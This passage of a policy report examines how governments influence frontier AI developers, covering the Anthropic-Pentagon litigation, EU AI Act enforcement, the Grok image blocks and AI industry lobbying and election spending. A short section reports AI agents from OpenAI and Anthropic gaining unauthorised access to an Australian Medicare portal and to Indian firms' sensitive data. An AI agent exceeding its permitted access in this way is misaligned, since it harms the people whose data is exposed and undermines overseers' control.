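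On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials filed in support. They noted that Hegseth announced the designation four days before he formally made it, and argued that the reasons came afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026) thought this one likely to succeed because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive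 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

Meanwhile the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advised that some contractors may have to report where they use Anthropic's products in government work, and stop using them there if the Pentagon tells them to. In September the Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", in an interview reproduced in *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026).

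But the exclusion has never been complete. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that by 1 December Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.2 to vetted cybersecurity teams in the American public sector through Amazon's government cloud.

### What rival developers accepted

A buyer's power over a developer depends heavily on whether it can buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that his department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May the department had agreed with xAI, Google and six other technology companies to use their AI in classified systems. If all of them had insisted on Anthropic's two prohibitions, the department would have had to accept those terms, go without their AI or try to compel them.

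OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In July it said its contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance, the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On their face, these terms include the limits Anthropic asked for and add a third.

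This has a few possible explanations. OpenAI's limits might only restate what the law already forbids, which would make them compatible with "any lawful use". They might allow exceptions that Anthropic's didn't. Or the department might have accepted terms from a friendlier company that it refused from Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge. Outsiders would need to compare the full contracts to know which explanation is right.

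### Binding law in Europe

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, including models that American companies sell in Europe. Since August 2025, developers have had to document their models, and developers of the most powerful ones have also had to test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. But the European Commission could not fine them for breaches until 2 August 2026.

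The Act sets out several steps that the Commission can take through its AI Office:

- Under Article 91 it can require a developer to hand over documents and information.
- Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents don't settle whether the developer complies or if it needs to investigate a risk on a European scale. It can request access to the model, including its source code.
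- Under Article 93 it can tell a developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Under Article 101 it can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission could fine a developer with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. It can fine developers for breaking the underlying duties, and also for withholding information, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, which makes stalling risky.

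The procedure is much slower than Hegseth's. The Commission must give the developer its preliminary findings and a hearing before imposing a fine, which the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase. The Act also lets companies that build products on someone else's model start a case by complaining to the AI Office about that model's developer.

It is uncertain how far the Commission has used these powers. It can request information without announcing it, so a lack of announcements is little evidence that it hasn't done so. No European case is as well documented as the Pentagon's. Outsiders also wouldn't easily notice if a developer had fixed a problem to avoid a fine.

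The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to models on the European market, so a developer can avoid most of these duties by restricting a model to its own staff or launching it only outside Europe. Europeans would then be safer from any harm the model might cause in Europe, but they would have no access to it and their regulator would have little say over it.

### New York and Illinois

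New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are small for a company that earns billions, so the law will probably work mainly by making developers disclose information that customers, journalists and other regulators can use.

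Illinois's SB 315 relies on audits, in which an auditor can check whether a developer follows its published safety plan. But an audit that finds failures changes nothing unless somebody acts on it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) argues that at most AI laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. The paper calls for an outside supervisor with the authority to stop a decision, and treats that authority as unproven until somebody has used or tested it.

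### Investigations and promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, can demand documents and testimony from a company without first proving wrongdoing. Reuters reported on 30 September that an FTC official had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun weeks earlier.

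An FTC inquiry requires a developer to answer questions, but not to change its models. It can lead to an enforcement case, which the FTC often settles by having the company agree to terms, with the risk of fines if it breaks them. It is not yet clear whether any developer has changed anything because of this inquiry.

A government can get commitments from developers just by asking, as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence shows. Six companies signed it on 29 September, and by 3 December they had agreed on deadlines for external auditors and internal controls. The Accord is voluntary, so it would not be illegal for a company to break its promise and dismiss its auditor.

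It's also hard to say how much of this the government caused. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that earlier in September, Amodei had committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman had made the same commitment for OpenAI. So at least those two signatories were already moving towards outside checks. The Accord may have had more effect on companies that had promised less, or on the deadlines.

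Rosenbacke and colleagues would probably not dismiss a measure for being voluntary. They examined fifty older ways of controlling powerful people and organisations and found that almost all began with one party adopting one rule. Banking supervision, for example, started as an agreement among the banks being supervised, and legislation made it binding only later. This is some reason to take small voluntary steps seriously. But the examples they discuss all lasted, so they can't show how many voluntary schemes failed.

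### Is informal pressure faster, and harder to contest?

Informal pressure can work faster than new laws, but the common view that it is faster than law in general is only partly right. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the Commission waited two years for its power to fine developers of general-purpose models. OpenAI, by contrast, limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request without any new law. Informal pressure is also commonly considered harder to contest than law.

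But an executive can use a legal power it already has just as fast. The June directive took two of Anthropic's models offline in an evening. Informal pressure can also fail completely, as Hegseth's ultimatum did. Speed seems to depend on whether officials need anyone else's agreement before they act, and on how much the developer stands to lose by refusing.

The evidence for the claim about contesting is stronger. When officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, they issued no order that OpenAI or its waiting customers could easily challenge in court. Anthropic sued only after the threats against it had become orders, and it won a suspension in California in less than three weeks. Lin treated Hegseth's post on X as an official decision that a court could review, so officials can't avoid court review just by announcing a decision on social media.

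Formal orders can also be hard to contest, especially when the government cites national security. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supply during a war. The court took more than six months to rule.

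The lawsuits also gave most people no direct say. Americans whom the military might monitor with AI were not parties, although one of the disputed limits was meant to protect them. The D.C. Circuit accepted briefs supporting Anthropic from civil liberties organisations, retired military officers, Catholic theologians and 149 former judges, but the majority still ruled against the company.

### What the change in Congress has altered so far

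Courts can cancel an unlawful punishment, but only after someone sues, and they must apply the law as the legislature wrote it. Much of the Anthropic dispute was about the meaning of a few words in two statutes. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product, which the D.C. Circuit read as not requiring malice. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wonders whether the law might now cover a cloud company that threatens to cut off service because the government hasn't paid its bills. Congress could settle that question with a short amendment.

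Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November 2026 but don't take control until January 2027, so little had changed in law by early December. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that the senior Democrats on House committees had already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents, including cases in which models act against their developers' intentions, to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Developers can decline for now, but from January those members will control the committees and can issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony.

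The executive can make it harder for Congress to get information from developers. Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities 'Have Been Entirely Opaque,' Judge Says* noted that Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their work, and to handle those requests jointly with it. Developers with federal contracts would presumably have to comply, at least for questions about that work. The White House could then be involved in how they answer a committee investigating the Pentagon's use of AI.

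Passing laws will be harder than holding hearings. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and Trump can veto whatever passes. The election may have helped the states more, because Congress is now much less likely to override state AI laws such as New York's, according to National Law Review.

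Some Democrats want to go further than any government has so far. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari called on 4 November for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. A pause would restrict which models developers may train, whereas the Pentagon fought over rules of use and the Commerce Department over release. It would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, and Trump recently described himself as "100% in favor of Super Intelligence".

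## What can countries without a frontier developer do?

The Commerce Department could take two of Anthropic's models offline in an evening because Anthropic is an American company. The Indian and Canadian governments have no such power. They can't impose export controls on another country's exports, and they buy far less AI than the Pentagon does. A government that doesn't control the supply of advanced chips can't threaten to withhold them either. It can regulate or block what a developer sells on its territory, but that helps only if it wants people to use a model less, or more safely, and in 2026 many of these governments wanted more access.

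### Why a large market may not be enough

Countries without large technology companies have often relied on the size of their markets for leverage over foreign ones. Software is expensive to write and almost free to copy, so a company gains from nearly every country it enters and usually accepts local rules to get in. In *Cut Off*, an essay written before the June directive, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that frontier AI is different.

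Leicht's argument starts with security. A developer that fears misuse gives a new model first to defenders, then to vetted customers, and to everyone else perhaps only once a better model exists. Leicht expects the American government to like this arrangement, partly because its intelligence agencies would want to know which software flaws a model can find before anyone repairs them. Some evidence supports this. In June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive cyber operations, according to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*.

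Developers also worry about theft. Someone could steal a model's weights from a poorly guarded foreign data centre. A rival could also train its own model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. If rivals can catch up this way within six months, a developer has only six months to earn back the cost of its research. Leicht therefore expects stricter identity checks and more conditions on foreign customers.

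Leicht thinks a buyer's size counts for much less when computing capacity is scarce. Every answer from an AI model uses chips and electricity, and developers have repeatedly run short of both. Suppose a developer can serve ten million heavy users and twelve million are willing to pay. If a country with one million of those users leaves, the developer loses almost nothing, because customers elsewhere are waiting. Leicht accepts that new markets still bring goodwill and future sales. American firms might also be offered capacity first. He doesn't think cheaper computing solves the problem, because it lowers the price of last year's abilities while the newest ones keep getting more expensive.

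Finally, the United States has interests beyond security. The Trump administration tends to link unrelated disputes, for example by threatening to withhold intelligence to break a deadlock over trade. Leicht expects an American government to eventually use access to AI in the same way. A country could then secure its data centres, pay the full price and still lose access over an unrelated dispute.

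Events since then have supported the points about security and American control more than the point about capacity. The June directive shut out foreigners on security grounds, whereas Anthropic later made its Fable line cheaper. The argument also depends on countries needing the best model rather than just a good one. That is plausible for cyber defence, where an attacker may have a better model, but much less so for summarising documents in a tax office.

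### How other governments responded to the cut-off

Mint's *India in talks with US for 'equitable' access to Anthropic's Mythos* reported in April that Indian officials were negotiating with the American administration for access to the model. In early June four Indian agencies got access, including CERT-In, which responds to cyberattacks. A source in Business Standard's *Govt's cybersecurity efforts get Anthropic's Claude Mythos boost* said some Indian IT firms might also get limited access if they formed small teams of people doing cutting-edge AI work. Aryan's *Cert-In War Room To Work On Frontier AI Models* reported that the American restrictions then halted the agencies' access.

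On 25 June S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, said in Washington that "we can't have abrupt cutoffs". According to *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026), American officials had explained how they would ensure that access was not a problem for "trusted partners". Krishnan described no binding commitment. Meanwhile, CERT-In practised on models that he said were 60 to 70 per cent as capable as frontier ones.

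CERT-In had regained access to Mythos by October, but an official told The Indian Express that it was running only small experiments in controlled settings. The model sits on servers that CERT-In doesn't control, and the agency didn't want to expose sensitive government data. This caution was reasonable, but it meant that India wasn't using the model on most of the critical systems whose flaws it was meant to find. Neither CERT-In nor Anthropic has published the terms of access.

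Reports conflict on whether the British government asked for an exemption. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Telegraph report that Britain had asked, and that a source close to Trump saw "zero chance" of an exemption. An administration official told the New York Post that exemptions even for G7 allies would be "completely illogical". But Prime Minister Keir Starmer's spokesman told Politico that Britain had made no such request, according to vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable* (2026).

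Britain's stronger source of influence was its AI Security Institute, which tests many developers' models before release. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, although the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Some British officials suspected that Anthropic was acting at the US government's request, but Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, relaying the Financial Times' account, noted that this was unconfirmed.

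Firmer evidence of American involvement emerged later that month. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the administration had asked the two companies not to give the institute new models until American authorities had reviewed them. So even expertise that developers value didn't guarantee access once the American government objected.

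The European Commission said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that Europe needed more technological sovereignty, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. It had already proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act that month. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) explains that the Act is meant to stop Europe's access to important AI from depending on foreign states. Canada's leader drew a similar lesson about relying on a few American firms, according to Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7*.

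None of these governments is known to have won an exemption. Their users got Fable 5 back only when everyone else did. Foreign complaints may have made American officials more eager to settle with Anthropic, but nobody has published evidence of this.

### Offering electricity in return for access

Leicht proposes that American allies offer cheap energy and favourable terms to companies that build data centres on their territory. In return, the companies would guarantee by contract that they will always provide frontier models. If a company broke its promise, the host could cut off the power, leaving an expensive data centre idle. If the US government forced the company to cut access, American firms with investments abroad would lobby against the order.

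Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute favours something similar, backed by credible threats over trade, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. If Leicht is right about capacity, the idea's strength is that it offers developers something they are short of.

But a contract can't oblige an American company to defy an American order. After the cut-off, Solicitors Journal advised lawyers to review clauses on export controls, suspension and *force majeure*, which excuses a party when events beyond its control prevent it from performing. The June directive took effect immediately, so a guarantee would not have kept Fable 5 running that weekend. A guarantee would protect access by leading American officials to expect trouble from their own companies and decide not to issue the order. Anthropic already had a strong commercial reason to object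 in June, and the restrictions still lasted more than two weeks.

Cutting power to the data centre would also hurt the host if its own hospitals and businesses ran other models there. The host needs enough electricity to offer in the first place. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen told The Decoder that Europe lacks large data centres and enough generation, and that German power generation has fallen back to its 1985 level. The bargain looks much better for a country with spare hydroelectric power than for Germany.

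### Bargaining together

A group of countries could refuse to negotiate separately and demand the same access for all its members. There was little sign of this in June. The Commission protested on behalf of the EU's members, India sought assurances for itself, and it is unclear whether Britain asked for its own exemption. G7 leaders had a working dinner planned with Amodei and other AI executives during the shutdown, but no joint demand is known to have resulted.

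If capacity is scarce, adding more customers to the group would help less than pooling things that developers or their suppliers can't easily get elsewhere. The Dutch company ASML makes machines essential for producing the most advanced chips, so a group that included the Netherlands could make a more serious threat than one that offered only buyers. The British minister Baroness Lloyd seemed to have this kind of leverage in mind when she told the House of Lords that Britain should develop technologies "that no one else can do without", as Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reported. But such leverage would take years to build, and the Netherlands would suffer most of the harm if Washington retaliated against ASML.

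The American offer of reliable access for "trusted partners" also makes it harder to keep a group of countries together, because each government has a reason to seek that status for itself and to avoid offending the official who grants it. In September Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Starmer, proposed a "single set of global principles and standards" for AI. Trump dismissed global regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard.

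### Relying on open weights, or building a model at home

An open-weight model that runs on a country's own machines would keep working after a sudden cut-off. It also lets an agency such as CERT-In keep sensitive data on its own premises. Thomas Vallianeth, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, told Business Standard that India may need to invest more in open-weight models and smaller models, and to buy from more than one region.

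The supply of future open-weight models is less secure. Many of the best come from China. Reuters reported that Chinese officials had spent a month consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The talks covered unreleased models. According to Business Standard, officials had no decision or fixed timetable. They also wanted to limit who could invest in Chinese AI start-ups, and had ordered Moonshot AI to get approval before taking foreign venture capital.

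China would give up a lot by restricting its models, since publishing them has made them popular with developers around the world. A Business Standard editorial suggested that a willingness to give up that advantage might point to genuine security concerns. If China did restrict its models, a country that relied on them would keep the ones already published but slowly fall behind. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned in The Decoder that nobody should count on companies to keep publishing weights, and argued that Europe needs several providers of its own.

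European researchers disagree about whether that is realistic. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants an "Airbus moment", after the aircraft manufacturer that several European countries built up together to compete with American firms. Röttger doesn't think Europe can develop a rival to Mythos or Fable 5. The best-known European developer, Mistral, was seeking money in June at a valuation of about $23 billion, which Semafor put at roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's. Leicht doubts that middle powers can build frontier systems now, though he thinks they should keep some ability to build.

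Most countries would do better to protect essential services than to race for the frontier. An editorial in Mint argued that ordinary business tasks can run on openly available models and that India should aim to keep healthcare, education, government and defence safe from decisions taken abroad. Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* reported that the Indian government began planning domestically controlled AI infrastructure after the cut-off. A weaker domestic system gives a government a fallback, which makes any threat to leave an American developer more believable, but it doesn't give the government a say in what that developer builds.

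### Blocking Grok

A government is in a stronger position when it wants a deployed model to do less. In early January 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, the chatbot made by X's owner xAI, to alter photographs of real women and children to show them in revealing clothing or sexual poses. India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it was doing about this. On 9 January, with several other governments also complaining, X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. The British government objected that this merely turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service.

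Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so a day later. On 12 January Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation under a law that allows fines of up to 10 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. California's attorney general announced his own investigation on 14 January. X said the same day that the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal.

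The Philippines also blocked Grok, then restored access within a week, after xAI promised changes. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, and Indonesia did so conditionally on 1 February. The European Commission didn't open a formal investigation until 26 January, so the investigation can't have caused the changes made before then, although the Commission's earlier criticism might have contributed.

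Since the first restriction came before any of the blocks, complaints and bad publicity probably had some effect on their own. The stricter rules came after two countries had blocked Grok and while regulators in larger markets were threatening legal action, so it is impossible to say how much the blocks and the threats each contributed. The blocks may have mattered most by showing other governments that blocking was practical. They also caused little disruption, because Indonesians and Malaysians could use other chatbots, and they gave xAI a clear way to regain access.

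The results were partial. The ban on editing applied to Grok's account on X in every country, so people in countries that had done nothing also benefited. The limit on generating images applied only where such images were illegal. Reuters reporters who tested Grok soon afterwards found that it still sometimes produced sexualised images of people, even when told that the subjects had not consented. A government that lifts a block because of a company's promise can find it hard to check whether the model has changed.

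India could not have pressured Anthropic in June by threatening to ban Mythos, because Indian officials wanted the model and the Commerce Department had already blocked it.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

In September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government began an inquiry. Business Standard described the breach as one of the first known cases of an AI agent hacking a public agency without authorisation. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as opening websites and running code, as well as answer questions.

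Blocking OpenAI's products in Australia would do little to prevent this, because an agent running on a server in another country can reach an Australian website even if Australians can't use ChatGPT. The government can secure the portal, but the developer decides how to train and contain the agent.

The remaining options are publicity and investigation. Albanese announced the breach himself, which made it hard for OpenAI to treat it as a private technical matter, and he warned other governments to check their own systems. An inquiry can establish what happened, but the website's records show only what the agent did there. OpenAI holds the records of what instructions the agent had and whether anyone at the company noticed. It isn't yet clear that OpenAI has changed anything because of the Australian inquiry in particular.

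India had a similar problem. CERT-In revealed that AI agents had gained unauthorised access to sensitive data belonging to Indian firms, and The Indian Express reported that the agents were Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Around the same time, Anthropic was giving CERT-In access to its Mythos model. A government in that position has a reason to complain quietly, because the company it wants to criticise can also withdraw its access to the model.

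## How do developers influence the governments that oversee them?

CERT-In had reason to complain about Anthropic's agents while it relied on Anthropic's model. Few agencies are in quite that position, but every government needs technical knowledge that developers have, and elected politicians need money for campaigns. Developers and their investors can use their knowledge and money to shape the rules that developers will have to follow.

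### What counts as regulatory capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. People often use the term more broadly, for any lobbying success by a big company. The paper's definition excludes bad laws passed without any company's help and good laws that companies persuaded officials to adopt.

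In a classic 1971 paper, the economist George Stigler argued that established companies may want strict regulation because it keeps out competitors. A $50 million licence, for example, would burden OpenAI much less than a start-up. Later writers added the opposite case, in which companies obtain rules that are too weak or get officials not to enforce them. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors.

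This definition requires some agreement about what the public interest is. The experts named 14 goals for AI regulation, and preventing harm was the only one that came up in nearly every interview. An official who cares most about innovation and one who cares most about safety could disagree about whether a weak law was the result of industry capture. Capture is therefore even harder to establish than influence.

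### What the experts said

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts in January and February 2024, including one group interview. The experts included congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and grantmakers, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company developing general-purpose models at the time. The interviewers showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

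| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby officials directly, in meetings and at events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund or promote researchers who may then influence officials |
| Information management | 9 | Choose what to disclose and what to withhold |
| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives |
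| Media capture | 7 | Influence journalists and their coverage |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Give money or favours to politicians |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delay the work of regulators or standards bodies |
| Information overload | 1 | Send officials more material than they can assess |

Agenda-setting resembles the "second face of power" that Bachrach and Baratz described, which is the ability to keep issues from coming up for decision. A company can tell legislators that regulation would make America lose a race with China, or publish a voluntary safety policy that later becomes the template for a law. It can also keep the discussion technical. A former congressional staffer compared debating companies on technical grounds to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military knows better and can produce more of. If these tactics keep a proposal from being drafted,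 researchers have no vote to study.

Academic capture can happen without anyone changing their mind for money. A company can give professorships, advisory posts and a larger audience to researchers who already agree with it. It can also supply computing power that universities can't afford, which encourages research that is useful to the company. Even if every study were honest, officials would still hear more from the company's side.

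The counts show how many interviewees thought a channel was important, not how much it changed policy. Showing interviewees a list of channels probably reminded them of some they would not have raised themselves. The researchers found some interviewees through referrals and their own contacts, and these interviewees may share opinions. Leaving out developers' current staff avoided an obvious bias, but those staff know best what their companies ask for in private. Even experts can't observe what a weak bill would have contained without lobbying.

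Most interviewees did not believe that industry had captured American AI policy, though many were concerned about its influence. The interviews took place before AI companies and their investors became major election donors. Only four interviewees thought donations were already important, and a fifth correctly expected them to become so. Donations would probably rank higher if Wei and colleagues repeated the study today.

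### Do donations buy meetings?

The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether campaign donations help people get meetings with policymakers, in a field experiment published in 2016 as *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members who lived in their districts. These members had all donated to political campaigns, but the organisation chose at random whether to tell each office so. When it did, senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often.

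Donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, and they are often better connected than other people, so they might get more meetings even if nobody cared about their donations. Most research on money and politics can't avoid this problem, but random assignment solves it. The people asking for meetings were similar in both groups, and the offices differed only in what they had learned about them, so the donations themselves, or what they implied about future donations, must have made the difference.

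The experiment measured access to decision-makers. It doesn't show that meetings changed how any member of Congress voted, and it wasn't about AI policy. An AI investor who spends $25 million through an outside group is also very different from a constituent who has given to a campaign. The investor could presumably get a meeting at least as easily, but the experiment didn't test that. A meeting could matter a lot on a technical question where a legislator has no opinion yet, and much less on an issue where voters are already angry.

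### Who got a hearing in Brussels and Sacramento

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Independent experts led the drafting in 2024 and 2025, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that developers still had an unfair advantage. Developers could attend dedicated workshops with the experts, while many other participants mostly had to submit questions online and vote for the ones they wanted answered.

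The imbalance extended beyond the code. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees cited a count in which 77 per cent of senior Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Business groups similarly took part more often in Gilens and Page's American data.

Unequal access doesn't prove that industry weakened the code. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the most powerful models had to assess, but the final compulsory list covers only four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers might have persuaded the drafters to drop discrimination, or the drafters might have decided that it wasn't specific to the most capable models or that other laws dealt with it. Determining which happened would require the drafters' reasons or records of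 what each side asked for.

Developers' support for the finished code is similarly ambiguous. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A company might sign because the code requires too little of it, or because it agrees with the aims. One interviewee suggested to Wei and colleagues that large companies may also want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. The rule could still be a good one even if a company supports it for this reason.

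Two California bills introduced in 2025 raise the risk that developers will influence the organisations that check them. SB 813 would let the state recognise private bodies that certify AI models as safe, and an early version gave developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405 would set up a state register of AI auditors and a way to report auditors' misconduct. A certifier that depends on developers' fees has a financial reason to approve their models. Wei and colleagues warn of "private regulator capture", in which companies influence the private bodies that oversee them, and recommend funding such bodies independently of industry.

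California's legislative committees publish lists of the organisations that support or oppose a bill, but the lists don't record motives. A developer might support SB 813 because it wants credible safety checks or because it wants protection from lawsuits, and an auditing firm might support AB 1405 because registration would bring in customers. The lists also don't show whether a supporter weakened the text. To learn that, one would have to compare successive versions and find out who asked for each change.

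### Two networks of AI money

The 2026 midterm elections, which chose the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, involved far more AI money than earlier elections. Most of it went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The two main networks each had separate arms for Democrats and Republicans.

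The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and supports light regulation under a single federal framework that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has a large stake in OpenAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

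Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* found that its non-profit arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections, although Amodei gave $1 million of his own. The stipulation probably matters less than it seems to, because Anthropic's money can pay for lobbying, which frees other donors' money for advertisements. Both companies stress that they are independent of the networks.

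NDTV Profit reported after the election, in a syndicated article, that Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million and that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed had won. Two races involving its candidates were still undecided. Public First said it had spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won.

Other published totals seem to conflict with these, mostly because they count different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted what donors had given. KIOS's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) used a figure from June, before the general-election campaign. Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms* left out dark-money groups, which don't disclose their donors.

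| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Over $180 million | Donations from AI companies, executives and investors to industry-linked groups | Campaign Legal Center |
| About $117 million | All spending by both networks, partly on Public First's own figures (the sum of $54 million and $63 million) | NDTV Profit |
| $79 million | Super PAC spending on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan, from Tech Influence Watch |
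| $50.7 million | Both networks' spending on the primaries | Sledge |
| $43.3 million | AI super PACs' spending on congressional races by June | KIOS, from OpenSecrets |
| Over $29 million | Direct spending on candidates by pro-AI groups only | Financial Express, from Newsweek |

State election spending, transfers to other committees and general advocacy probably account for most of the gap between $117 million and $79 million. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race, which a count limited to House and Senate races would miss. Outsiders can't fully reconcile the figures, partly because Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

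None of these AI totals was the largest in the election. NDTV Profit reported that Elon Musk spent more than $445 million and that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent $166 million. The AI networks were modeled on Fairshake, which builds a very large fund, supports friendly candidates in both parties and attacks a few opponents so that other politicians will avoid the subject.

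### Alex Bores and Darline Graham

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-sponsored the RAISE Act and ran in the June Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) counted nearly $19 million in support from three AI-focused committees, presumably including Public First's. Bores finished a close second.

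The effect of Leading the Future's $8 million is hard to determine. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters didn't choose an opponent of regulation. Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future, and advertisements from both sides made him much better known in a crowded field. An observer quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) took Leading the Future's failure to celebrate as a sign that it knew it hadn't caused Bores's defeat.

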